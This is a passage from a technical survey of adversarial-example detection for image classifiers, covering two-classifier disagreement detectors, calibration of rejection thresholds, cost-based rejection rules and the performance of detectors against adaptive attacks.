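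Their argument depends on the transform losing information. If the transform were reversible, a linear classifier could undo it and learn the same boundary as the primary classifier. For two simple kinds of classifier and normally distributed data, they prove a lower limit on how often the outputs will differ by a given amount on attacked images, assuming the outputs stay close on legitimate ones. This limit falls to zero if the transform is reversible. For deep networks, their evidence is experimental.

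The detector, a small network with two layers, receives the difference between the outputs for each class:

S(x) = (f₁(x) − g₁(x), …, f_K(x) − g_K(x))

Here f is the primary classifier and g the second. If the outputs are probabilities, the differences for the earlier photographs are (−0.25, 0.25, 0) for A and (−0.25, 0, 0.25) for B. The detector can still distinguish a dog from a truck, which it couldn't do from the L1 distance. But the differences don't show how confident the classifiers are, because two that are both certain of "cat" give the same list of zeros as two that are both undecided.

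Tian and colleagues also train the detector to recognize harmless disagreements. They add random noise to legitimate images, as strong as the attack's changes, and sort the clean and noisy images by whether the classifiers agree. The detector learns to distinguish attacked images, harmless images on which the classifiers agree and harmless images on which they disagree. The system accepts images in either harmless category, so a disagreement leads to rejection only if it resembles those that attacks cause.

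The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 when the training and test attacks match. The Mahalanobis detector, which Tian and colleagues used for comparison, measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary images.

| Attack | Tian and colleagues, ResNet34 | Mahalanobis, ResNet34 | Tian and colleagues, VGG19 | Mahalanobis, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 97.1% | 93.7% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
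| FGSM | 94.8% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 99.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.4% | 92.7% | 96.6% | 89.1% |
| CW | 96.6% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 78.8% |

The two-classifier detector did better on every attack except FGSM. Tian and colleagues argue that large FGSM changes hardly count as successful attacks because they distort the image too much. In a test on house numbers, their detector did best against small FGSM changes and fell behind only as the changes grew.

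When the test attack differed from the training attack, the AUC with ResNet34 stayed between 90.3% and 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the shared curved regions, which they expect different attacks to reach. They also claim that the detector is robust against an attacker who knows it, but *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later challenged this claim with attacks designed to evade the detector.

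These results don't show how much training a detector helps. Neither Monteiro and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues compared their detector with a fixed distance between the outputs of the same two classifiers, and a fixed score can do very well when the pair is well chosen. The only legitimate images Tian and colleagues trained on were ones that the primary classifier labels correctly, so their detector had no examples of the ordinary mistakes that cause many disagreements in use.

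### Fusing internal features instead of outputs

A classifier has discarded most information about individual pixels by the time it produces its probabilities. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, combine two networks at an earlier stage, one that processes the image and one that processes a map of its noise. Neither network produces a class label, so they are not a pair of classifiers, but the method shows what fusing features can add.

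Fixed filters make the noise map by estimating each pixel from its neighbours and subtracting the estimate from the actual value. Attacks tend to increase the differences between neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a measure of these differences averaged 342 for clean images, 375 for images attacked with the basic iterative method and 424 for images attacked with PGD.

Each network produces a list of features for every position in the image. The fusion step, bilinear pooling, multiplies each feature from one network by each feature from the other at the same position, then adds up each pair's products over the whole image. A large total can show that two features occur in the same places, for example a smooth surface and strong noise. With 512 features from each network there are 262,144 pairs, so Gao and colleagues use a compressed version with only thousands of numbers. Two more layers turn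 these numbers into a decision.

Fusing features can catch attacks that fusing outputs misses. If an attack makes two classifiers agree confidently on the wrong label, their probabilities may look normal, but the altered pixels can still leave a trace in the noise. A detector that fuses features also needs no access to the primary classifier. However, it can reject an image for noise that would not have changed any label, which fusing outputs avoids when both classifiers handle the noise well. The traces that the feature-based detector learns may also be specific to one attack.

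Gao and colleagues trained versions of the detector on three different attacks and tested each on five, using ten ImageNet classes. MIM is an iterative attack with momentum, and SPSA estimates gradients from a classifier's outputs. The table shows detection rates:

| Trained on | FGSM | MIM | PGD | SPSA | Basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
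| MIM | 98.2% | 96.4% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 79.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 69.5% | 68.8% | 69.7% | 64.2% | 69.9% |

PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in starting from a randomly altered image, yet training on PGD gave far better results. The detector trained on the basic iterative method missed 30% of the images made with that same attack, so its poor results were not only a failure to generalise. The attack's fainter noise may have made it harder to learn from. Gao and colleagues used PGD for all their later training because it did best in this comparison, but an operator facing unknown attacks couldn't choose a training attack this way.

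Adding a network can also make detection worse. The training attacks all had a perturbation budget of 8/255. When PGD had a budget of 2/255, the fused detector caught 70.2% of attacked images, while a detector that used the noise alone caught 88.8%.

The paper doesn't report false rejection rates, but its other figures rule out very low ones. An attacked image that the detector rejects always has a higher score than a legitimate image that it accepts, so the AUC must be at least the detection rate times the share of legitimate images accepted. For SPSA, the PGD-trained detector had a detection rate of 99.4% and an AUC of 96.7%. It therefore accepted at most 97.3% of legitimate images and rejected at least 2.7%.

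### Attacks missing from the training data

A trained detector depends on the attacks its designers chose for training, and an attacker may use a different one. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) warned of this for small classifiers trained on examples from one attack. Gao and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested the side branch designed by Metzen and colleagues. After training on the basic iterative method, the branch caught 97.6% of images from that attack but only 0.6% of FGSM images.

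An independent test of Tian and colleagues' detector was also less encouraging than their own. *AED-PADA* (2024) trained it on ten attacks, one at a time, and tested it on seven others. Average accuracy was 70.5% in one set of tests and 68.0% in another, which suggests that the detector misses many unfamiliar attacks or rejects many legitimate images. These figures aren't directly comparable with an AUC above 90%, because accuracy depends on the threshold and the attacks were different.

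*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) helps separate these two failures. It trained detectors on FGSM and PGD attacks against a ResNet18, then tested them on CW attacks, first on the same network and then on a different one, FourierNet. The false rejection rates below are calculated from its accuracy and detection figures, assuming half the test images were attacked.

| Detector | Detection, ResNet18 | False rejections, ResNet18 | Detection, FourierNet | False rejections, FourierNet |
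|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 51% | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| Feature squeezing | 90% | 10% | 91% | 44% |

The Mahalanobis detector, which learns from attacks, missed them. Its false rejection rate stayed the same, so an operator monitoring complaints from legitimate users would not have noticed the failure. Feature squeezing, which doesn't learn from attacks, still caught them on the new network but rejected nearly half of legitimate images. The paper's own method detected 100% and 97% of the attacks, though its designers had more reason to tune it than the competing methods.

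Some detectors do generalise, particularly between similar attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.8% on other gradient attacks after training on FGSM alone. But the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was only 84.4% on TIPIM, described in the paper as a physical perturbation. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a detector trained on PGD remained strong on four other attacks, including CW and AutoAttack. These results are AUC figures, however, so they don't show whether the threshold chosen for PGD would still work on the other attacks.

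A detector's accuracy can be much lower than its AUC. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained small detectors on 51 measurements of an image's texture, edges and frequencies. One of them, a multilayer perceptron, was 99.5% accurate on CW attacks after training on them. On DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images, the same detector had an AUC of 99.2% but was only 86.2% accurate. It still gave nearly all attacked images higher scores than legitimate ones, but many of those scores were too low to trigger a rejection.

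Training on several attacks is an obvious remedy, but it makes generalisation harder to measure. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each, and explicitly avoids the term "attack-agnostic" because every attack was in the training data. A proper test has to leave whole families of attacks out of training, not just individual images. The choice of training attacks can also affect legitimate users. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that LID, a detector based on distances between internal features, had a high false rejection rate on every dataset except MNIST when trained on attacks such as PGD or CW.

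A detector that learns only from legitimate images doesn't depend on predicting which attack will come, but it also can't learn which disagreements are typical of attacks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) takes this approach, combining features from several layers of a network and measuring how far they depart from the normal pattern.

An operator can also keep the trained detector and use legitimate images only to set its threshold. In the DAmageNet test, if the detector accepted nearly every legitimate image, its accuracy of 86.2% means it caught only about 72% of attacks. Its AUC was 99.2%, so with a threshold that rejected 5% of legitimate images, it would have caught at least 84% of attacks.

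## Setting the threshold for rejection

To turn a graded score into a decision, the operator must choose a threshold. One way is to set the share of legitimate inputs that the system may reject, which requires only a collection of legitimate inputs. Another is to weigh the harm of a rejection against the harm of a wrong answer, which also requires the correct labels.

### Calibration on legitimate inputs

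The operator runs the detector on legitimate inputs, sorts their scores and places the threshold so that only the tolerated share lies above it. Yun and colleagues give an exact version. For n calibration scores and a tolerated false rejection rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The system rejects any input that scores above the threshold. With 999 scores from legitimate inputs and α = 5%, k is 950, so the threshold is the 950th lowest score. A new legitimate score is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions: below the lowest score, between two neighbouring scores or above the highest. Fifty of these positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false rejection is 5%.

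This holds for scores of any kind, but the calibration inputs and the future ones must be exchangeable, meaning that they differ only by chance. This is why Yun and colleagues keep a separate group of images for calibration. They also found that a threshold can reject too many legitimate images when people start submitting a different kind of image. Recalibrating on the new kind brought the rejection rate for legitimate images back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in five tests.

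A very small calibration set gives no usable threshold. With 18 scores and α = 5%, k is 19, but there is no 19th score, so the formula sets the threshold to infinity and the system accepts every input. Setting α = 5% requires at least 19 calibration images, and α = 1% requires at least 99.

Even with enough images, the 5% false rejection rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn. A single set may contain unusually many difficult photographs, which raises the threshold, or unusually few, which lowers it. If no two scores are equal, the actual false rejection rate follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. The table shows the range that contains this rate 95% of the time when the operator aims for 5%.

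| Calibration images | Threshold | True false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 0.1% to 17.6% |
| 99 | 5th highest | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 999 | 50th highest | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 500th highest | 4.6% to 5.4% |

An operator who sets the threshold with 99 images could easily reject twice as many legitimate users as intended, and wouldn't know it without testing on more images. Halving the width of the range of likely rejection rates takes about four times as many images.

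Yun and colleagues calibrated one threshold on 5,000 images and tested it on another 5,000. It rejected 5.58% of the test images instead of the intended 5%. Chance variation in the two samples typically produces an error of about 0.44 percentage points, so the gap isn't evidence of a fault in the method.

Calibration of this kind controls only the false rejection rate, not the detection rate.

### One threshold for each predicted class

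A single threshold usually rejects legitimate inputs from some classes more often than others. Suppose the primary classifier labels 500 legitimate calibration images "cat" and another 500 "ship". Cats resemble dogs, so the second classifier often gives "cat" only moderate support, while few things resemble a ship. A threshold of 0.50 might reject 45 of the cat images and 5 of the ship images. The overall rejection rate is then 5%, but it is 9% for cats and 1% for ships.

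Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each predicted label, so that about 5% of the legitimate images with that label are rejected. In the example, the threshold for "cat" might rise to 0.70 and the one for "ship" fall to 0.15, so that the system rejects 25 images with each label. In their experiments on three datasets, the overall false rejection rate averaged between 5.13% and 5.55%.

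These thresholds reject the same share of images for each predicted label, but the harm to users can still differ between labels. Suppose the primary classifier was wrong about 75 of the 500 cat images and 5 of the 500 ship images. All 25 rejected cat images could have had wrong labels, in which case users lost no correct labels, but at least 20 of the 25 rejected ship images had correct labels.

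Class-specific thresholds also make some labels easier to attack than others. With the thresholds above, an attacker who wants the answer "ship" has to make the second classifier give that label a probability above 0.85, while for "cat" anything above 0.30 is enough. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can aim for the one with the lowest threshold.

Rare classes need a default threshold, because the formula of Yun and colleagues would otherwise accept every input with a rare label, making that label an obvious target for attackers. When fewer than 20 calibration images have a given label, Vashagh and Razavi-Far use the 95th percentile of all the scores together. That minimum is close to the 19 images the formula needs for a rate of 5%.

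A threshold set from 20 images is still erratic, as the first row of the table shows. A higher minimum would make the thresholds more stable, but it would leave more classes under the shared threshold, which has unequal rejection rates. Collecting more images isn't always practical. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 20 images per predicted label requires at least 20,000 legitimate images, and 99 per label requires at least 99,000.

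### Deriving the threshold from costs

A 5% limit is a convention and does not reflect how much harm a rejection or a wrong answer does. Chow published the standard rule for weighing the two in 1970. The rule can be stated by assigning a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection. If the label has a probability e of being wrong, answering has an expected loss of e and rejecting has a loss of c. Rejecting is therefore better when e exceeds c.

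*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of classes and allows c to differ from one input to another. The system rejects if the largest class probability is at most 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers if that probability is 0.85 and rejects if it is 0.75. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so it is enough to know whether the probability is above 0.8.

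Some errors are worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states a general form of the rule, in which the system rejects when the expected loss from answering reaches c, the loss from rejecting. Suppose a road sign is a speed limit with probability 0.95 and a stop sign with probability 0.05, and mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit has a loss of 10. Answering "speed limit" then has an expected loss of 0.5. If c = 0.2, the system should reject, even though that answer is very probably right.

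Chow's rule uses true probabilities, which a classifier's outputs only estimate. A suspicion score isn't a probability of error, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the label is wrong 60% of the time. To apply the rule to a two-classifier detector, the operator can group labelled calibration images by score and count the errors in each group. Suppose the primary classifier mislabels 8% of the images with scores near 0.40, 15% of those near 0.60 and 30% of those near 0.80. With c = 0.2, the threshold belongs between 0.60 and 0.80, where the error rate reaches 20%.

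Each further rejection also avoids fewer errors on average. Suppose the system rejects every input whose probability of error is above 0.5, and the operator lowers this limit slightly. The newly rejected inputs have a probability of error of about 0.5, so 100 more rejections avoid about 50 errors. At a limit of 0.05, another 100 rejections avoid only about 5. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes this as a curve of errors against rejections, whose slope equals the limit. An operator who fixes the false rejection rate at 5% therefore also sets how much a rejection counts relative to an error, perhaps without knowing it. This ratio equals the error rate among inputs that score right at the threshold.

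Chow's rule applies the same limit on the probability of error to every class, so it rejects more often in classes where the classifier is often wrong. If the probabilities are accurate and errors cost the same in every class, equalising the rejection rates can only raise the total cost. But the probabilities are rarely accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they are impossible to know exactly in practice, and describes a method that limits the rejection rate for each class. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors, and proposed several thresholds tied to the classes. Separate thresholds can correct for a classifier that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

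The same costs can also show whether a whole system is worth using. On unaltered digits, the single certified network of Jonas and Evans had an error rate of 5.0%, while their best pair had one of 1.5% and rejected 6.0%. The average cost per digit is 0.050 for the single network and 0.015 + 0.060c for the pair, so the pair is cheaper only if

c < (0.050 − 0.015) / 0.060 ≈ 0.58

On legitimate inputs alone, then, the pair is worth using if a rejection costs less than 0.58 times as much as an error. Suppose a bank uses the pair to read cheques, a misread digit costs £20 to put right, and a clerk can check a rejected digit for £1. Then c is 0.05 and the pair is clearly worthwhile. If a rejection loses the customer, c could be close to 1 and the bank should keep the single network.

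This comparison overstates the benefit of rejection, because some of the improvement comes from having two networks. With averaging, the same pair had an error rate of 3.0% and rejected nothing. Rejecting on disagreement is better than averaging only if c is below 0.25. For the group of ten networks, the limit is 0.51 when compared with the single network and 0.14 when compared with averaging. Attacks would raise these limits by an amount that depends on how common the attacks are.

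### Why an attacker breaks Chow's rule

An error rate measured on past inputs is useful only if future inputs resemble them, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't. Suppose a service receives 10,000 legitimate images a day with scores near 0.10, and the primary classifier mislabels 100 of them. The probability of error at this score is 1%, so with c = 0.2 the system should accept these images.

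An attacker then finds a way to make adversarial images with the same score and submits 3,000 of them. Now 3,100 of 13,000 images, or 24%, have wrong labels, and rejecting every image with this score has a lower expected loss than accepting them, even though 9,900 of them are legitimate and correctly labeled. If the operator lowers the threshold to reject these images, the attacker can look for adversarial images with even lower scores, or stop, in which case the system will still reject legitimate images at the lower threshold.

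An operator who plans for the worst case doesn't need to estimate how often attacks occur. For each image, the tester finds the change within the perturbation budget that would cause the greatest loss. This requires assigning a loss to the rejection of an altered image. Many evaluations set that loss to zero because the attack didn't produce a wrong label.

### Charging more for rejecting small changes

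Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that leaving rejections of altered images unpenalised rewards systems that reject almost all such images, including many they could have labelled correctly. Their example is CCAT, which trains a network to be less confident on attacked images and rejects images with low confidence. On MNIST, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits. With changes of up to 0.4, it also avoided accepting a wrong label for 75.5% of digits, if rejecting an altered digit is not counted as an error. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, a change no larger than 0.02 could make the system reject them.

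A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign may need a human to take over, so Chen and colleagues make the cost of a rejection depend on the size r of the change. The cost is highest for an unaltered image and never rises as r grows. The argument is that a system should be able to label a barely altered image, while rejection may be the best available outcome for a heavily altered one. They use two versions:

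step: cost = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp: cost = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

Here ε is the perturbation budget, α₀ is the fraction of that budget within which rejection counts as a full error, and t controls how quickly the ramp falls. With ε = 8/255, rejecting an image altered by 2/255 incurs a loss of 0.56 when t = 2 and 0.32 when t = 4. With the step version and α₀ = 0.1, the loss is zero.

The total robust loss combines these rejection costs with wrong answers, averaged over all images. An image contributes 1 if any altered version within the budget gets an accepted wrong label. Otherwise it contributes the highest rejection cost the attacker can cause, which comes from the smallest change that triggers a rejection. A deployed system can't calculate r because it never sees the original image, so the loss is for testing. A tester could use it to compare thresholds for a two-classifier detector.

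Chen and colleagues also propose CPR, a defence that rejects inputs close to a boundary between classes. For each input, CPR runs a short PGD attack within a small radius on an adversarially trained network, and rejects the input if the attack changes the label. This resembles comparing the labels of two classifiers, except that both labels come from the same network, one for the original input and one for the altered copy.

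An example shows why this can beat a network that never rejects. Suppose the budget is 8/255, every image lies 6/255 from the nearest boundary, and the system rejects anything within 2/255 of a boundary. A change smaller than 4/255, half the budget, leaves the image more than 2/255 from the boundary, so the system accepts it with the right label. A change of the full 8/255 can push the image at most 2/255 past the boundary, where the system still rejects it, so no attack within the budget gets a wrong label accepted. Without rejection, the attacker could fool the network on every image.

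Chen and colleagues use the rejection radius as the threshold and set it by calibration. On CIFAR-10, they chose a radius of about 1.4/255, which rejects about 5% of the legitimate images that the network labels correctly. The 5% excludes legitimate images that the network mislabels, so the overall false rejection rate can be higher.

Each system faced attacks designed for it. Some attacks searched for wrong labels that the system would accept, and others for small changes that would make it reject the image. The table gives the total robust loss, where lower is better, at perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The comparison system uses the same adversarial training as CPR but rejects images on which the network has low confidence.

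| Cost of rejecting an altered image | Low confidence | CCAT | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, free | 0.060 | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| MNIST, step, α₀ = 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.926 | 0.042 |
| MNIST, ramp, t = 2 | 0.075 | 0.945 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, free | 0.500 | 0.723 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10, step, α₀ = 0.05 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10, ramp, t = 2 | 0.503 | 0.984 | 0.438 |

CCAT's loss depends heavily on how rejections are penalized. On MNIST, it rises from 0.168 to 0.926 when rejecting an input perturbed by up to 5% of the budget counts as an error. The other two systems' losses hardly change, because those systems rarely reject such inputs.

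CPR does best in every row except the MNIST ramp. Chen and colleagues explain that digits with small changes are easy to label correctly, while CPR tends to reject those with larger changes, and the ramp still penalizes those rejections. An attacker who can use the whole budget could make this version of CPR reject or misclassify at least 99.6% of MNIST digits, so one who only wants to deny users an answer would have little trouble.

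On CIFAR-10, wrong answers remain the main problem. A loss of 0.429 is better than 0.500 but too high for most uses, and it rose to 0.781 when the attack budget doubled to 16/255. CPR is also slow, because each CIFAR-10 image takes ten forward and backward passes for the attack and two more forward passes for the labels. A two-classifier detector needs one forward pass through each network.

### Learning to reject under attack

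A system can also learn during training when to reject, if the training loss includes a penalty for rejecting. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, study this for linear classifiers with two labels. Such a classifier adds up weighted input values, and the sign of the sum gives the label. The system rejects the input if the sum is within ρ of zero. The loss is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label, and d, a number below 0.5, for a rejection.

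If the squares of the weights add up to 1, an attacker with an L2 budget of γ can lower m by at most γ. The loss under attack is therefore the ordinary loss with both limits moved up by γ:

loss = 1 if m < −ρ + γ, d if −ρ + γ ≤ m ≤ ρ + γ, and 0 if m > ρ + γ

With ρ = 0.3, γ = 0.1 and d = 0.2, an input with m = 0.35 normally gets the right answer, but an attacker can lower m to 0.25 and cause a rejection, so the loss is 0.2. The system would normally reject an input with m = −0.25, but an attacker can turn that rejection into a wrong answer, so the loss is 1. The loss for a rejection doesn't depend on the size of the change, unlike in the scheme of Chen and colleagues.

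This loss jumps between three values and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient, and training has to use a smoother substitute. Shah and colleagues prove that no convex substitute leads to the same classifier as the real loss. Convex losses are the usual choice for linear classifiers because training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. They propose two non-convex losses that appear to work in their numerical checks, but they tested these losses only on synthetic data.

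*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies what any rejection rule could achieve. In its setting, a detector must decide which of two known sources produced a set of samples, some of which an attacker may have replaced. The detector can also reject the samples, which counts as an error only if there was no attack.

Suppose one coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 70%, and the detector sees 1,000 flips of one of them. It could answer "30% coin" if between 25% and 35% are heads, "70% coin" if between 65% and 75% are, and otherwise reject. An attacker who can replace a tenth of the flips can raise the share of heads from about 30% to about 37%, which causes a rejection but not a wrong answer. Wider ranges would reduce false rejections, but an attacker could then cause a wrong answer by replacing fewer flips. In one version of the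 problem, Managoli and colleagues prove that a detector of this kind is optimal as the number of samples grows. The error rate the operator chooses for the case without an attack determines the best possible protection against both kinds of wrong answer.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) shows how much it helps to know exactly how legitimate samples behave. A learner receives T inputs one at a time, most of them ordinary and some chosen by an attacker, and must answer or reject each one. It then learns the correct label, but never whether the input came from the attacker. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but a rejection counts only if the input was ordinary.

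Earlier work shows that a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can limit the growth of its errors to the logarithm of T, the number of inputs. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge the number of errors can grow with the square root of T, even for a very simple kind of classifier. For a million inputs, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, though both results leave out constant factors.

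In their proof, the attacker divides the inputs into about √T blocks, only one of which contains ordinary inputs. The learner can't identify that block, so each rejection has about a 1 in √T chance of counting as an error. The attacker also arranges the labels so that the best available guess has about the same chance of being wrong. Whether it rejects or guesses, the learner makes about √T errors over the T inputs.

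The attacker in this proof can submit any input, not only slightly altered ones, so the result doesn't apply directly to image detectors. It is still a reason to calibrate on images from a trusted source rather than on live traffic, where the operator can't tell which inputs came from an attacker.

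## What an attacker who knows the rule can achieve

An attacker who knows both classifiers, the fusion rule and the thresholds needs only one suitable image. For an original image x with correct label y, a detector based on the support score fails if some altered image x′ and some wrong label k satisfy

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = k ≠ y, and p₂(k) > 1 − τₖ

Here f(x′) is the primary classifier's label for x′, p₂(k) is the probability the second classifier gives to k, and τₖ is the threshold for that label. With a threshold of 0.60, any p₂(k) above 0.40 is enough. If the system compares labels instead, the last condition is that the second classifier also labels x′ as k.

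An attack therefore exists if, for some image within the budget, the primary classifier outputs k and the second classifier gives k enough support. An attacker who knows both classifiers can search for such an image directly, so a low transfer rate doesn't show that the pair is safe. For example, if the second classifier rejects 99 of 100 images that fool the primary one, the attacker can submit the remaining one.

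### When the two sets of errors overlap

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much two networks' errors overlap. On MNIST, they looked for changes at right angles to each other that each fooled one network, with an L2 budget of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.18. They found about 44 such changes per image, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network with more layers. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15 changes that fooled the first, of which 2 also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these changes still fooled the first convolutional network 80% of the time and the second 63%.

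They also measured how far an image has to move before each classifier changes its label. For most pairs, the gap between the two class boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one, so an attack that crosses one boundary needs to go only a little further to cross the other. When one of two networks was adversarially trained, the average distance to the standard network's boundary was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.63, so a change of about 2.3 would typically cross both. Robust classifiers have improved since then, and Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks on standard classifiers barely affected recent robust ones.

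These measurements count any wrong label, even if the two classifiers give different ones. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) calls it targeted transfer when both give the same wrong label. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes targeted transfer as far rarer on ImageNet than transfer to any wrong label, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls it much more difficult. This difficulty helps the defender against an attacker who has to rely on transfer. It helps less against an attacker who can try every wrong label on both classifiers, and not at all in a two-class task, where two classifiers that are both wrong always agree.

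Two classifiers don't always share adversarial inputs. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks didn't transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, although each was fooled by attacks aimed at it directly. *TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on the similarity of the networks' gradients and on the networks' smoothness, which limits how quickly a gradient can change as the image changes.

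Adam and colleagues proposed a detector with perpendicular gradients, but *TRS* shows that perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent transfer. If two class boundaries zigzag sharply, they can run side by side and still have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere, so an attack that crosses one will usually cross the other. In smooth networks, the gradient at the original image still describes the network's behaviour a short distance away, so perpendicular gradients do offer protection against transfer.

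A simple case shows how much differences between the networks' gradients help against an attacker who targets both. Suppose each network is linear, so its gradient is the same at every input, and an L2 change of 3.0 along that gradient is just enough to make the network choose "dog". If the angle between the two gradients is θ, the smallest change that makes both networks choose "dog" is 3.0 / cos(θ/2). That is 3.0 for parallel gradients, 4.2 for perpendicular ones and 6.0 at 120 degrees. If the gradients are perpendicular, an attacker with a budget of 4.0 could fool either network alone but would need a larger budget, such as 4.5, to fool both at once.

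### Training the second classifier on attacks against both

Many early detectors failed once researchers designed attacks against them, and *GraphRectify* (2026) still warns that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that seem reliable against other attacks. An adaptive evaluation must therefore attack both the classifier and the detector's score. It must also confirm that the attack fools the classifier and stays within the budget, because a failed attack can look like a successful defence.

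Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed their detector and its evaluation around an attacker who knows the rule. They trained a ResNet-18 as the primary classifier on 70% of the training images and then froze it. They trained the second classifier on most of the same images, with attacks aimed at both networks. They used another 15% to choose which version of the second classifier to keep, and the last 15% to set the class thresholds.

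The training attacks used seven gradient steps, and the main test attacks used 80. Each test attack started from an image that the primary classifier labelled correctly and had to reach a wrong label chosen in advance. The researchers collected 1,000 successful attacks for each test, 100 per wrong label, and repeated the experiment three times. The table shows the average bypass rate.

| Attack | Budget | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
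|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| CW | L2, 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

PGD was the only attack used in training. The detector did equally well against the other two L-infinity attacks, but they are not very different from PGD. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the AutoAttack test ended with 80 steps of PGD against the detector. The similar results are some evidence that the attacks didn't simply get stuck, although a better search could still find more images that the detector accepts.

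The other four detectors in the study did much worse. Each used a score from the primary network alone: its highest probability, its energy (a combination of all its logits), a simplified Mahalanobis distance, or the output of a small model trained on its internal activity. When PGD targeted each detector's own score on CIFAR-10, bypass rates were 98.0% to 100%. The AUCs were all about 3% or lower, so the attacked images almost always looked less suspicious than legitimate ones.

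In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the full method accepted 53.8% of successful attacks, while a version that wasn't trained on attacks accepted 99.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of this training, because the second classifier starts as a copy of the primary one. Without attacks to learn from, it probably stays close to a copy, and a copy can't detect attacks because it never disagrees with the original. The result doesn't show how a separately trained second classifier would have done.

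Han and colleagues tested something closer to that. Their vision transformer, which wasn't trained on attacks, gave an AUC of 58.1% when PGD targeted both it and a standard CIFAR-10 classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported 79.1%. The networks and attacks differed, but the gap suggests that training on attacks helps even when the alternative isn't a copy.

Making the training attacks imitate the internal activity of genuine images improved accuracy on legitimate inputs but may have weakened detection. The bypass rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 was 57.2% with this imitation and 51.1% without it.

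A bypass rate of 57.2% also understates what an informed attacker can do, because it applies to one photograph and one wrong label. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can try nine on CIFAR-10, and one who can use any photograph can try several. If each attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 98.6% of the time. An attacker with copies of both classifiers can make these attempts privately and submit only an image that passes, so the operator would never see the failures. The detector offers more protection when the attacker needs a particular label for a particular image.

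### Whether L2 attacks are really harder to detect

The CW results on CIFAR-10 and house numbers suggest that the detector can't handle L2 attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it only on L-infinity attacks, which spread small changes over the image. An L2 attack can change a few pixels by much more than 8/255, and the second classifier wasn't trained on such images.

But the L2 attacker also had a larger budget. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an L2 budget of 3.0 includes every image that the L-infinity budget allows. Spread evenly, it allows every value to change by about 14/255. With a perfect search, the L2 attacker would do at least as well as the L-infinity attacker, even against a detector that handled both kinds of change equally well.

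The comparison depends on the size of the image, because larger images have more values to change:

| Colour image | L2 distance if every value changes by 8/255 |
|---|---|
| 32 by 32 pixels | 1.74 |
| 64 by 64 pixels | 3.48 |
| 96 by 96 pixels | 5.22 |

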